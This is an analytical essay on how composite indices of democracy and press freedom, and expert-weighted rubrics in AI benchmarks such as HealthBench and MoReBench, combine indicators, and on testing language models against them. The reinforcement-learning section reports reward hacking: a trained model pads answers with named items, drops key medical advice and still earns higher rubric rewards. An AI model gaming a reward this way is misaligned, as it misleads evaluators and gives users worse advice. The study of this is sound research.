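Freedom House and Polity both use addition, without V-Dem's product term.

| | V-Dem electoral index | Freedom House | Polity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0 to 1 | 0 to 100 | −10 to 10 |
| Rule | Half average, half product | Sum of 25 questions worth up to 4 points each | Democracy points minus autocracy points |
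| Emphasis | Elections and the freedoms that support them | Civil liberties, worth 60 of the 100 points | Limits on the executive, worth up to 4 of 10 democracy points |
| Right to vote | A separate component | Covered by broader questions | Not scored |

Freedom House's analysts and advisers review and agree on scores together, whereas V-Dem's coders never see one another's answers. Freedom House also weights every question equally, so the number of questions in a category determines its weight, as in RSF's questionnaire. The ten questions on political rights are worth 40 points in total, and the fifteen on civil liberties are worth 60.

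South Africa under apartheid shows how much the choice of components can matter. Most of the population couldn't vote, but Polity doesn't score suffrage and gave the country a fairly high democracy score. V-Dem's index was much lower. A language model that rated apartheid South Africa as undemocratic would look accurate against V-Dem and too harsh against Polity. The United States in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries is a milder case. Polity gave it almost perfect scores for long periods, while V-Dem's electoral democracy scores rose gradually as more people gained the vote and fraud declined.

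V-Dem and Freedom House classify India differently. Democracy Without Borders reports that V-Dem counts it among the world's autocracies, where V-Dem estimates that 74% of people now live. Freedom House gave India 66 points in its 2024 report and still counted it as an electoral democracy. India has roughly 18% of the world's population, so counting it as a democracy would lower V-Dem's figure to about 56%. The formula may explain part of the difference. Freedom House gave India 33 of 40 points for political rights but only 33 of 60 for civil liberties. V-Dem includes freedom of expression and association in its electoral index, and because of the product term, low scores on them can lower the whole index.

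Such cases can occur even when indices correlate highly. Across all the available data, Coppedge and colleagues found that V-Dem's electoral index correlates at 0.85 with Polity and at 0.90 with Freedom House's political rights rating. They treat these figures as only limited support for their index, partly because they doubt the validity of the other two.

The correlations between indices also limit how closely a language model can match several of them at once. A model that reproduced V-Dem's scores exactly would correlate with Polity at 0.85. A model that correlated with V-Dem at 0.99 could reach at most 0.92 with Polity, so a researcher who reports 0.99 with one index has also shown that the model departs from the other. The highest correlation a model could have with both equally is √((1 + 0.85)/2), or 0.96.

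Researchers can also avoid choosing a formula. International IDEA's *GSoD Indices Technical Procedures Guide* (2026) describes a dataset that tracks many attributes of democracy from 1975 to 2025 but doesn't combine them into a single index. Testing a language model against separate attributes would show where it disagrees with the experts, without anyone having to decide how much each attribute matters.

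### Language models as democracy coders

Studies of language models have mostly tested the earlier stage, where coders answer questions. Weidmann and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 the wording of 54 V-Dem indicators and asked them to score 171 countries for 2023. For each country, they calculated the correlation between a model's 54 answers and V-Dem's. The average across countries was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama 3.1.

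These correlations are within countries, so they measure whether a model can tell a country's stronger points from its weaker ones. This is a different and harder task than telling Denmark from Libya, so the figures aren't comparable with the 0.85 and 0.90 above. Some of the agreement could still come from differences between the questions. If nearly every country scores higher on one question than on another, a model can get that difference right without knowing anything about the country.

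Weidmann and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings were less favourable than those of V-Dem's coders by an average of 0.28 of a step, while Llama's were more favourable by an average of 0.50. The gaps were largest where the coders disagreed most. The standard deviation among coders averaged about 0.25 of a step in Switzerland and Denmark, compared with about 1.25 in Rwanda and Libya. Coders generally disagreed more about poorer and less democratic countries.

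Llama's small gaps in countries like Denmark may be partly an artefact of the scale, because a model can't be more favourable than the experts when they have already chosen the best answer. GPT-4o could have scored those countries lower and mostly didn't, so its close match there is better evidence than Llama's.

If a human coder consistently scored low, V-Dem's statistical model would attribute this to strict thresholds and adjust for it. The same adjustment could remove much of the average gap for a language model, because the model rates every country and so provides many comparisons. Some disagreement would remain, since the gaps vary from country to country. V-Dem's method also assumes that coders make independent errors, but a language model may have learned from the same reports as the coders, or from V-Dem's own scores.

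None of this tests V-Dem's formula for combining the components, which can also change the pattern of disagreement. For example, a language model might agree with V-Dem that suffrage and elected officials both score 1, but score the other three components 0.1 lower than V-Dem does.

| V-Dem's score on the three components | Model's score on them | V-Dem's index | Model's index | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
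| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.68 | −0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

The model is equally strict with both countries, but the gap in the index is three times as large for the freer one. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the model was biased against democracies, as Loaiza and colleagues did in their study of press freedom. RSF adds its indicators, so this effect can't explain their result, but it could mislead anyone who repeated their study with V-Dem's index.

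In October 2026, Denney and DiGiuseppe published results for three newer models on 53 of the indicators. GPT-6 Luna is a low-cost OpenAI model, Qwen3.8-27B has downloadable weights, and JEV, from the company TypeSafe, returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The last two columns show how often each model gave exactly V-Dem's answer.

| Model | Average correlation | Average difference | Exact match, all answers | Exact match, answers changed since 2022 |
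|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |

The newer models are closer to V-Dem's average level than the older ones, but GPT-6 Luna's correlation is the same as GPT-4o's, and Qwen's is lower. These aren't the strongest models of 2026, so the results don't show the best that current models can do. All five models did much worse on the 877 answers that had changed since the previous year.

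### Recall of published scores

Because V-Dem's scores are public, some of this agreement may come from scores that were in the models' training data. Researchers can guard against this by using scores that V-Dem released after a model's training ended. Weidmann and colleagues chose version 14, from March 2024, for this reason. Denney and DiGiuseppe used the same version, but the newer models in their study were trained after its release and may have had an advantage.

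The later release rules out only recall of the 2023 scores, although Weidmann and colleagues regard it as ruling out contamination. V-Dem had published scores for 2022 a year earlier, and about 90% of the answers didn't change between the two years, so a model could have got that share right by repeating memorised 2022 answers.

GPT-4o and Llama hadn't memorised the whole dataset, or they would have matched far more than half of the answers. They could still have learned some of the scores, or a general verdict such as "electoral autocracy" that helped them guess many answers. The answers that changed from the previous year are useful because a model can't get them right by repeating the old ones.

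Neither model could have seen the 2023 release, and on answers that had changed, GPT-4o's exact matches fell by 13 points and Llama's by 17. These drops fit the recall explanation but don't prove it, because changed answers may simply be harder. Denmark's scores seldom change and are easy to guess, while a country in a political crisis may be difficult even for its coders to score.

Suppose V-Dem lowered a country's score from 3 to 2. If a model's wrong answers are usually 3 and seldom 1, it is probably relying on old information, which could be old scores or old news. Researchers would therefore also need to compare the answers V-Dem changed with unchanged ones that had similar scores and similar disagreement among coders.

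Testing changes over longer periods can also remove some of the agreement that comes from knowing a country's general reputation. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor* compared Claude Opus 4.8's scores for the power of society with V-Dem's index of civil society in twelve countries, using both the scores themselves and their changes from one decade to the next. For France, the rank correlation fell from 0.87 for the scores to 0.40 for the changes, and for Britain it fell from 0.70 to 0.21. But it was higher for changes in six countries, including Iran, where it rose from 0.45 to 0.60. Some of the series had only six periods, so the individual figures are unreliable.

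*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* also proposes testing models on counterfactual histories. A researcher might describe a Chile in which the 1973 coup failed and ask the model to score the following decade. If the model still gave Chile the low scores that V-Dem gives the Pinochet years, that would suggest it was recalling those scores instead of using the events described. This test shows whether a model responds to events, but there are no expert scores for the imagined decade to check its answer against.

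The cleanest comparison would use scores that have not been published yet. V-Dem has published new data every spring for the past decade, and version 16, from March 2026, covers 2025. Researchers could save a model's answers before the next release and then compare them with the new scores, focusing mainly on scores that changed.

### The dispute over democratic decline

V-Dem's scores show democracy declining around the world. In 2024, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned this in the journal *PS: Political Science & Politics*. They looked at more factual measures, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. The difference could mean that coders had become more pessimistic, or that leaders had found subtler ways to weaken democracy, which the factual measures missed. Little and Meng couldn't rule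 out the second explanation but thought the evidence didn't establish it.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom help run V-Dem, replied in the same issue. They argued that factual measures also depend on judgement, because someone has to decide what to count, and that these measures leave out much of what democracy means. For example, a government can lose an election after years of putting pressure on judges and broadcasters. They also disputed that coder bias explained the decline.

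V-Dem's statistical model isn't enough to settle this. It allows thresholds to differ between coders, but in Pemstein and colleagues' equations, each coder's thresholds stay the same over time. If every coder gradually became stricter, the model would record a decline in democracy. V-Dem checks for sudden jumps in coders' recent scores, but according to Coppedge and colleagues, it investigates only the most extreme cases, usually under 1% of active coders. This check could miss a slow change shared by most coders. V-Dem could detect such a change by having coders rate the same descriptions of the invented countries several years apart.

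Little and Meng's objection is about change over time, so it doesn't show that V-Dem's scores for any one year are too low. The relevant test is whether a model's scores fall less than the coders' scores between, say, 2013 and 2023. Llama's favourable scores for 2023 don't support the objection, because a model that is half a step too favourable every year would show the same decline as V-Dem.

Even that result would be hard to interpret. A model's ratings might show the same decline because its training data included news reports about V-Dem's findings, or a smaller one because the data included too little about recent events. Researchers could avoid part of this problem by giving a model factual descriptions of countries in different years, with the names and dates removed. If the model rated the later descriptions no lower than the earlier ones while V-Dem's scores had fallen, that would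 be some evidence that the coders' standards had changed. But the descriptions would have to include the subtler kinds of pressure, and someone would have to judge which ones.

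## Marking schemes in which experts assign points

V-Dem's coders answer questions about a country, and V-Dem's researchers decide how much each answer counts. In many tests of AI models in medicine, law and ethics, experts both write the rubric for each task and decide how many points each criterion is worth.

A rubric is a composite index of a single response. The criteria are its indicators and the points are its nominal weights. A grader, usually another language model, gives each indicator a value of 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is a weighted sum of these values.

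A criterion is either met or missed, so its range can't change and its points have a definite meaning, which is the value of meeting it instead of missing it. If one criterion is worth six points and two others are worth three each, meeting the two smaller ones exactly makes up for missing the large one. Experts make this comparison in swing weighting, but a rubric's instructions may not require it. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, has designers give each criterion up to ten points according to its "clinical and informational importance". An expert can do this without considering whether two three-point criteria make up for a six-point one.

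### HealthBench and MoReBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, tests models on 5,000 health questions. Physicians wrote the criteria for each question and gave every criterion between −10 and 10 points. Negative points are for things a response shouldn't do, such as giving harmful advice. The score is

(points of all the criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

Suppose a rubric has three criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and a fourth that subtracts 8 points for harmful advice. A response that meets the 10-point and 4-point criteria but also gives the harmful advice scores (10 + 4 − 8)/20 = 30%. Without the harmful advice, it would score 70%.

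A response can score below zero, and descriptions of HealthBench differ on how to handle negative scores. The code in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises each negative score to zero before averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows the official method, averages first and adjusts only the final mean. If three responses score 80%, 40% and −60%, the model gets 40% under the first method and 20% under the second. The difference is largest for a model that usually responds well but occasionally gives a dangerous response.

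Every question counts equally towards the average, however many points its rubric contains. A mistake worth −8 therefore takes away 20% of the question's marks if the positive points add up to 40, and 80% if they add up to 10. The number a physician assigns is meaningful only in relation to the rest of that rubric.

*MoReBench* applies the same approach to moral reasoning. Its 1,000 scenarios range from deciding whether to eat a friend's unappealing cooking to deciding whether an AI agent should bend reporting rules to get medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria. They weighted each one 1 (slightly important), 2 (important) or 3 (critically important), or -1, -2 or -3 if it described something that makes the reasoning worse.

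One expert wrote each rubric, and another reviewed it and could add or edit criteria. *MoReBench* presents the large number of rubrics as a way to capture a range of views. The rubrics do capture a range across scenarios, but no two experts weighted the same rubric independently, so the scores don't measure how much moral philosophers disagree about any particular weight.

According to the description of the scoring, a response should get 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse. The printed formula is

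(sum of sgn(p) × r × p) / (sum of |p|)

where p is a criterion's weight, r is 1 if the response fulfils the criterion and −1 if it doesn't, and sgn(p) is the sign of the weight. But sgn(p) × p is always positive, so a response that fulfils a negative criterion gains points for it. The formula also runs from −1 to 1, not from 0 to 100.

The next table applies each formula to a rubric with weights of 3, 2, 1 and −3. Both responses meet the criteria worth 3 and 2 and miss the one worth 1.

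| | HealthBench formula | *MoReBench* as described | *MoReBench* as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the harmful suggestion | 83% | 89% | 0.11 |
| Makes the harmful suggestion | 33% | 56% | 0.78 |

The mistake is probably only in the notation. Elsewhere, *MoReBench* counts a negative criterion as satisfied when the response avoids it. If r has that meaning, the formula ranks responses correctly.

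Six experts wrote reasoning of about 500 words for 30 of the scenarios, and their high-quality versions scored 0.53 on average. That is about three-quarters of the total weight if the scale starts at −1, but only about half if it starts at 0. Either way, the experts' best attempts fell well short of full marks, so a model that beats them may just cover more of the rubric items. A second group argued for the opposite conclusions and scored 0.55, which is some evidence that the rubrics don't favour one side of a dilemma.

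Long responses have more chances to meet criteria, so *MoReBench* also reports a second score, the average score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average response length in characters. The largest model in a family never came first before this correction, but did in four of the five families after it. The correction left the experts' weights unchanged, yet it reversed a conclusion about whether bigger models reason better.

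### What "critical" is worth

The *MoReBench* experts rated 33% of their criteria critically important and another 46% important. An average rubric has 23 criteria, and their weights add up to about 52 (ignoring signs), so a response that misses only one critically important criterion still gets 94 out of 100.

The number of criteria on a subject also affects how much that subject counts. About 8% of the criteria concern avoiding harmful advice, and the models already satisfied 81% of those on average. If these criteria carry typical weights, satisfying all of them would add only about 1.5 points to the average model's total.

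A smaller rubric shows how much depends on the points assigned to each label. Suppose it has one critical criterion, three important ones and four minor ones.

| What the response misses | Score with 3, 2 and 1 points | Score with 5, 2 and 1 points |
|---|---|---|
| The critical criterion | 77% | 67% |
| Two important criteria | 69% | 73% |
| All four minor criteria | 69% | 73% |

If the critical criterion is worth three points, a response that misses it scores higher than one that misses only minor criteria. The order reverses when the critical criterion is worth more than four points, and we can't tell from the word "critical" whether an expert would give it more or less than that. If the scale stops at 3, the expert can't give it more than four.

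Some experts may mean that meeting the other criteria cannot make up for missing the critical one. To express that in points, they would have to give the critical criterion more than the other seven combined, which here is more than ten points.

### Tests of the weights

*GAPS* (2025), another medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench because people weighted each criterion "without a transparent rationale", and derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines. Guidelines can support the claim that a response should recommend a certain test, but they help much less in deciding how many points that recommendation should earn relative to a clear explanation.

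Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, compared experts' points with a panel's opinion of which criteria were essential. They used 60 human-written rubrics for professional tasks and technical command-line work. Five panel members voted on each criterion, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between votes and points within each rubric. They couldn't do this for 12 rubrics because every criterion had the same number of votes. Among the other 48, the average correlation was only 0.20. It was negative in ten, where the points tended to favour criteria that fewer panel members considered essential.

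GPT-5.5 played all five members of what the abstract calls an expert panel, using one-line profiles such as an interventional cardiologist or a clinical documentation auditor. Like the "virtual experts" played by GPT-4, these members aren't independent, so the result shows only that the rubrics' authors disagreed with GPT-5.5, and only human specialists could tell us who was right.

Votes are also a crude measure of importance. All five members could call two criteria essential even if one matters ten times as much as the other. With only six possible vote counts and a limited number of criteria, some slightly negative correlations may also be due to chance.

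For each rubric, they also calculated what share of the points a response keeps if it fails the essential criterion with the fewest points and meets every other criterion. The average was 95%. This figure depends less on the panel, because any rubric with about 20 criteria of similar weight would give much the same result, whoever decides which ones are essential.

A better test of weights needs an independent standard. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, used six datasets of paired responses in which one response was already labeled as better. They removed any existing weights from the rubrics and checked how often different weightings gave the better response the higher total. They propose setting weights with a version of the analytic hierarchy process in which GPT-4.1 compares criteria in pairs and picks the one that matters more, without rating how much more.

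| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights assigned directly by GPT-4.1 | Less weight on overlapping criteria | Weights from pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
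| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

Weights from pairwise comparisons beat equal weights every time, but only by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues chose some of the method's settings separately for each dataset, which may have raised these figures. Reducing the weight of overlapping criteria, without considering their importance, achieved about 60% of the average gain. Equal weights therefore seem to do worse largely because they count the same quality several times.

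No expert assigned points in this study, so it doesn't show that experts' points are better than equal points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not know enough to judge importance in a field like healthcare.

Sometimes the weights don't affect the ranking. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave 70 management consulting tasks to three AI research agents. Half of each score was the share of yes-or-no checks that the response passed. The other half was the average of five marks from a former consultant, each from 0 to 3. If any of the five marks was 0, the whole response scored 0.

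OpenAI's o3-deep-research averaged 61.4, Google's Gemini 52.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 38.5. The order stayed the same under four other weightings, and no average moved by more than about 1.5 points. (The text and a table caption print the order backwards, but the scores are clear.)

All four alternatives gave the checks less than their original half of the weight, so none tested the effect of giving them more. That effect can be calculated from the published figures. With all the weight on the checks, the scores would be about 60, 54 and 37. With all of it on the consultants' marks, they would be about 63, 51 and 40. The order is the same in both cases, so no split of the weight between the checks and the marks could change it.

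The rule about zeros mattered far more than the weights. Without it, Claude's average would have been 50.2, and its gap behind o3 would have fallen from 23 points to 11. Asthana and colleagues also set a stricter standard for work that a client could use, requiring at least 80% of the checks and an average mark of 2.5. o3 met that standard on 11 tasks and the other two models on nine each, a difference too small to tell them apart.

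### Mistakes that no criterion mentions

Changing a rubric's weights can't make up for something the rubric leaves out. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to medical questions, had a language model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, and scored both versions with the same rubric. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high left the score unchanged.

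On HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, a tie was the most common result. The original answers on HealthBench won only about 20 percentage points more often than they lost, and they won a majority of comparisons for just three of the 13 kinds of error. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change a diagnosis or treatment.

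The errors were artificial, so the results don't measure how often models make such mistakes unprompted. But they show that a rubric can give an error zero weight even though no physician would say it deserves that. Rubrics worked best when a criterion named the specific fact that was wrong, but nobody can list every wrong dose in advance. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each kind of error, the grader caught 91% of the invented evidence but also flagged real studies as fabricated.

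### When the total becomes a reward

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward. If p1 to pm are the model's chances of meeting each criterion, and the points are w1 to wm, the expected reward is

(w1p1 + w2p2 + ... + wmpm) / (sum of the positive points)

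An increase of one percentage point in p1 is worth the same whether the criterion is easy or hard. Training therefore tends towards the points that are easiest to get.

In the rubric with one critical criterion worth 3 points and four minor criteria worth 1 point each, a certain amount of training might raise either the chance of meeting the critical criterion by 10 percentage points or the chance of meeting each minor one by 20. The first improvement would add 0.3 points to the expected total and the second would add 0.8. Training on the critical criterion would add more only if that criterion were worth more than eight points. Weights that correctly express importance can therefore be wrong as a training reward, because they leave out how hard each criterion is.

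The argument that weights hardly matter is also weaker in training, because it assumes that scores on the criteria rise together. They often do in ordinary answers, since a doctor who gets the diagnosis right usually mentions the right tests too. But a model in training can learn to mention the tests without getting better at the diagnosis. A mistake in the weights that would have put a few answers in the wrong order in a test can then affect everything the model writes.

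*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) shows this happening with medical questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on rubrics whose points they added up in the usual way. They then measured the model's coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is its score on HealthBench's criteria for each specific question, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is its score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the response clearly states that the user needs emergency care.

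| Version of Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on added points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on added points, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Trained on added points, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the grader | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric, the study's remedy | 35.0 | 36.8 |

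Training raised coverage by more than five points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. Two other language models that compared answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of cases.

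This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than rewording an answer changed it. A model could therefore drop the key advice, add a medical term and still get a clearly higher reward.

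Different weights didn't help in this experiment, although a large enough weight would have solved the problem in the example above. A model can collect easy points from many criteria at once, so it may still have more to gain from those points after a moderate increase in the weight of the important criteria.

The study's remedy, ProRubric, changes how the points combine. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A group with criteria worth 3, 2 and 1 earns six points if the response meets all three and none otherwise, so meeting the minor criterion earns nothing without the critical one. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the response contains.

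ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 without losing coverage, but it recovered less than 40% of the appropriateness lost in training. Points are still added across groups, so the model could still gain by writing more, and its answers were about three times as long as before training. The improvement may not come from all-or-nothing marking, because a grader that read the whole list and gave one overall score did almost as well, as did a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group (36.3). In all three schemes, no criterion earns points on its own.

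Language models did all the grading here, and the main results come from two small models, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. The effect also varied by subject. Training on added points lowered appropriateness by 29 points in medicine and 11 in science, but raised it by 16 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

Yang and colleagues found more benefit from weights. They trained three small models on ordinary user requests and tested them on general chat, with a correction for length. Qwen3-4B won 42.1% of comparisons before this training, 43.7% after training with equal weights, and 46.4% after training with their importance weights. The two studies can both be right, because better weights helped where adding points already worked reasonably well but didn't fix training in medicine, where adding the points was the main problem.

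### Alternatives to adding points

The simplest alternative is to make some criteria compulsory. In the example with eight criteria, responses that missed the critical one would fail, and the rest would be ranked by their points on the other criteria. It would no longer matter whether the critical criterion was worth three points or five. Experts would still have to agree on which criteria are compulsory, and they would have to keep the number small. An average *MoReBench* rubric has seven or eight critically important criteria, so most responses would fail if all of them were compulsory.

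Some benchmarks give credit only when a model meets every requirement. *InclusionMed* (2026) compares models on several medical tests, including PhysicianBench, where a model succeeds on a case only if it passes every checkpoint. Passing some checkpoints can't make up for failing another, but one small error is enough to fail the whole case. If a case had 20 checkpoints and a model passed each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would succeed on only about 36% of cases. The model would also fail a case if the grader wrongly marked one checkpoint as failed.

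The benchmark in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) allows for such mistakes. It has 129 criteria at four levels of importance. To pass, a spreadsheet must have the right final figures. It may violate one other criterion at the highest level, two at the next, three at the third and two at the lowest.

They chose these limits partly because their AI grader wrongly reports a violation in 1.8% of the cases where there is none. If they tolerated no violations, a perfect spreadsheet judged on 109 criteria would pass only about 14% of the time. With the limits, it passes about 95% of the time, but some spreadsheets with real faults pass too.

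An agent can earn most of the points and still pass few tasks. One version of Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 90% of the points, yet no agent passed more than 16% of the tasks. Many criteria concern layout and format, so an agent that returned the original file unchanged would usually get about 50% of the points.

A strict pass rule is less useful as a training reward, because a model can learn from a set of its answers only if their rewards differ. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the criteria into one group, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sampled sets. Appropriateness was as high as with several groups, but coverage was 1.5 points lower.

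## Can one weighted total be the true answer?

Studies that score a model against an index or a rubric often treat the total as the correct answer, or "ground truth" in the language of machine learning. Few of them explain why. The argument would have to go roughly like this:

1. Experts know the cases, such as how free the press is in Uruguay.
2. Their weights for the indicators express the same expertise.
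3. The weighted total is therefore the true score.
4. A model that gives a different score is therefore wrong.

### What experts know and what they choose

The claim that experts know the cases is the easiest to defend. A lawyer who registers companies for a living knows more about it than most people do. But an index may need a kind of knowledge its experts lack.

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked about 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized company. More than 15,000 lawyers, accountants, officials and other specialists answered its questions, including how many days it takes to start a business. In a separate survey, the Bank asked business owners how long they had waited for an operating licence. *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), an outside review of the index, cites a 2015 comparison that found a correlation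 of nearly zero between the two measures across countries.

Both groups may have been right. The experts estimated how long an invented company would take if it followed every rule to the letter, while the owners reported what had happened to them. The experts knew the law well, but that didn't mean they knew what it was like to run a business under it. In 14% of cases, a country's score on a topic also depended on answers from only one or two experts.

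None of these experts chose the weights, so their authority can't justify the weights. The Bank gave each of ten topics a tenth of the total, much as RSF gives each of its indicators a fifth.

When experts do set the weights, their knowledge justifies only part of their choice. The rest depends on their values, and knowing a country well doesn't make those values correct.

### Indicators as effects and as parts

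Even if experts scored every indicator perfectly, whether the total is a true score would depend on how the indicators relate to what the index measures.

In a reflective model, the indicators are effects of a single hidden quantity. Three thermometers in a room all respond to its temperature, each with some error. For indicator i,

xi = λiη + ei

where η is the hidden quantity, λi is how strongly the indicator responds to it, and ei is the error. The weights then have a right answer, because some weights estimate η more accurately than others. If the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to λi divided by the variance of ei.

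Suppose the thermometers respond equally to temperature, but their errors have variances of 1, 1 and 4. The best weights are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11, which give the weighted average an error variance of 0.44. Equal weights give 0.67. Giving the third thermometer half the weight raises the variance to 1.13, which is worse than the variance of 1 from reading one good thermometer alone.

Data can also count against a reflective model. If the hidden quantity is the only thing linking the indicators, the correlation between any two standardised indicators is the product of their λs. With four indicators, r12 × r34 must then equal r13 × r24. For λs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, both products are 0.30. If the data depart far from this rule, one hidden quantity can't explain the correlations. Data that follow the rule still don't show what the hidden quantity is.

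In a formative model, the indicators are parts that together make up the concept, as the events make up a decathlon score. The decathlon's points tables set how many seconds in the 1,500 metres make up for a metre in the shot put, and therefore what it takes to win. Different tables would reward a different kind of athlete, but they wouldn't measure the same thing more accurately. Removing the running events would make the decathlon a different contest, unlike removing one of several thermometers, which only makes an estimate of the temperature less precise.

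Lorenz and colleagues regard indices of wellbeing, prosperity, social cohesion and human development as formative. They conclude that no set of weights has priority over another unless the people using the index agree on the theory behind it. They think such agreement is unlikely, if not impossible, when an index is used to judge governments or their policies.

One way to tell the two models apart is to imagine changing only one indicator. Putting ice on a thermometer lowers the reading but doesn't cool the room. But if a parliament repeals a law that sends reporters to prison for insulting the president, the press is freer, even if nothing else changes.

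### Press freedom, wellbeing and drug harm

By that test, most indicators of press freedom are parts of it. RSF's definition lists several kinds of interference and danger, and removing any of them makes journalists freer. Experts' answers about a single part can still be effects of that part. When five V-Dem coders rate the same country's record on political killings, their answers all depend on that record, so V-Dem can use the data to estimate how reliable each coder is. But V-Dem can't determine from the data whether to add or multiply the components of democracy.

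Wellbeing is harder to classify because researchers disagree about what it is. Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* describes three conceptions that psychologists use: a balance of good over bad emotions, satisfaction with one's life, and flourishing, which includes strengths such as competence and a sense of meaning. If wellbeing is life satisfaction, the answers to several survey questions about it could be effects of one judgement, and researchers could estimate the best weights. If it is flourishing, competence and meaning are parts of it rather than effects of it.

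Life satisfaction is one of the 11 dimensions in the OECD's Better Life Index. Someone who thinks wellbeing is just life satisfaction would treat the other ten as possible causes of it, and would weight income by how much money raises satisfaction, which is a question for research. Someone who thinks health is good in itself would reject this method because it gives health no value beyond its effect on satisfaction. Choosing a measurement model for wellbeing therefore requires a view of what makes a life go well.

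Drug harm is also made up of parts, such as overdose deaths, thefts and policing costs. These are the harm itself, not symptoms of some underlying harmfulness. Better data could correct the expert panels' scores for deaths, but no data could show how many thefts are as bad as one death. A drug therefore has no true total harm score for a panel to discover.

### Value judgements inside a measurement

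An index can include value judgements and still be scientific. Alexandrova defends "mixed claims", which are empirical claims about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable depends on a moral, political or similar value judgement. One example is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being". Researchers can test this against data, but only after deciding what counts as well-being.

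In a mixed claim, a value judgement is part of what the claim means. Values also affect scientific decisions, such as what to study or how much evidence to require before withdrawing a dangerous drug, but the claims involved can still be free of values. "This model underestimates press freedom" is a mixed claim too, so nobody can test it without first adopting a standard of press freedom.

Alexandrova discusses the philosopher Ernest Nagel's older proposal for keeping values out of science. Nagel distinguished appraising (endorsing an ideal and judging whether something meets it) from estimating (judging how far something has the features of a given ideal), so that scientists could estimate without appraising. Alexandrova argues that some claims should remain mixed, because scientists shouldn't have to restate every claim about wellbeing in value-free terms.

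Nagel's distinction still helps assess the last step of the ground-truth argument, that a model with a different score is wrong. If researchers give a model RSF's definition, questions and scoring rules, they are asking it for an estimate, and a false answer about a country's libel law is a mistake. If they ask only how free the country's press is, the model also has to choose a standard, so it could have the same facts as RSF's experts and still reach a different total.

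Alexandrova's rules for using mixed claims are to make the value judgements in a measure explicit, check whether they hold up under disagreement, and consult the relevant parties. Each of the main positions on weights relies on something like one of these rules.

The economist Amartya Sen, whose ideas helped to shape the Human Development Index, defends partial orderings, which place one case above another only if it ranks higher under every admissible set of weights. Other pairs stay unranked. Sen accepts these gaps because the concept being measured may be too vague to settle every comparison, and because, even if it isn't, people can act on the comparisons they agree about without waiting for the rest.

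In the earlier example of four countries scored on safety and law, all the weights that experts accept put A, B and C above D, but different weights put A, B and C in different orders. Sen's approach would therefore test a model on only three of the six pairs. That is a fairer test, but it leaves out the comparisons that people are most likely to argue about, and a newspaper can't turn the partial ranking into a league table.

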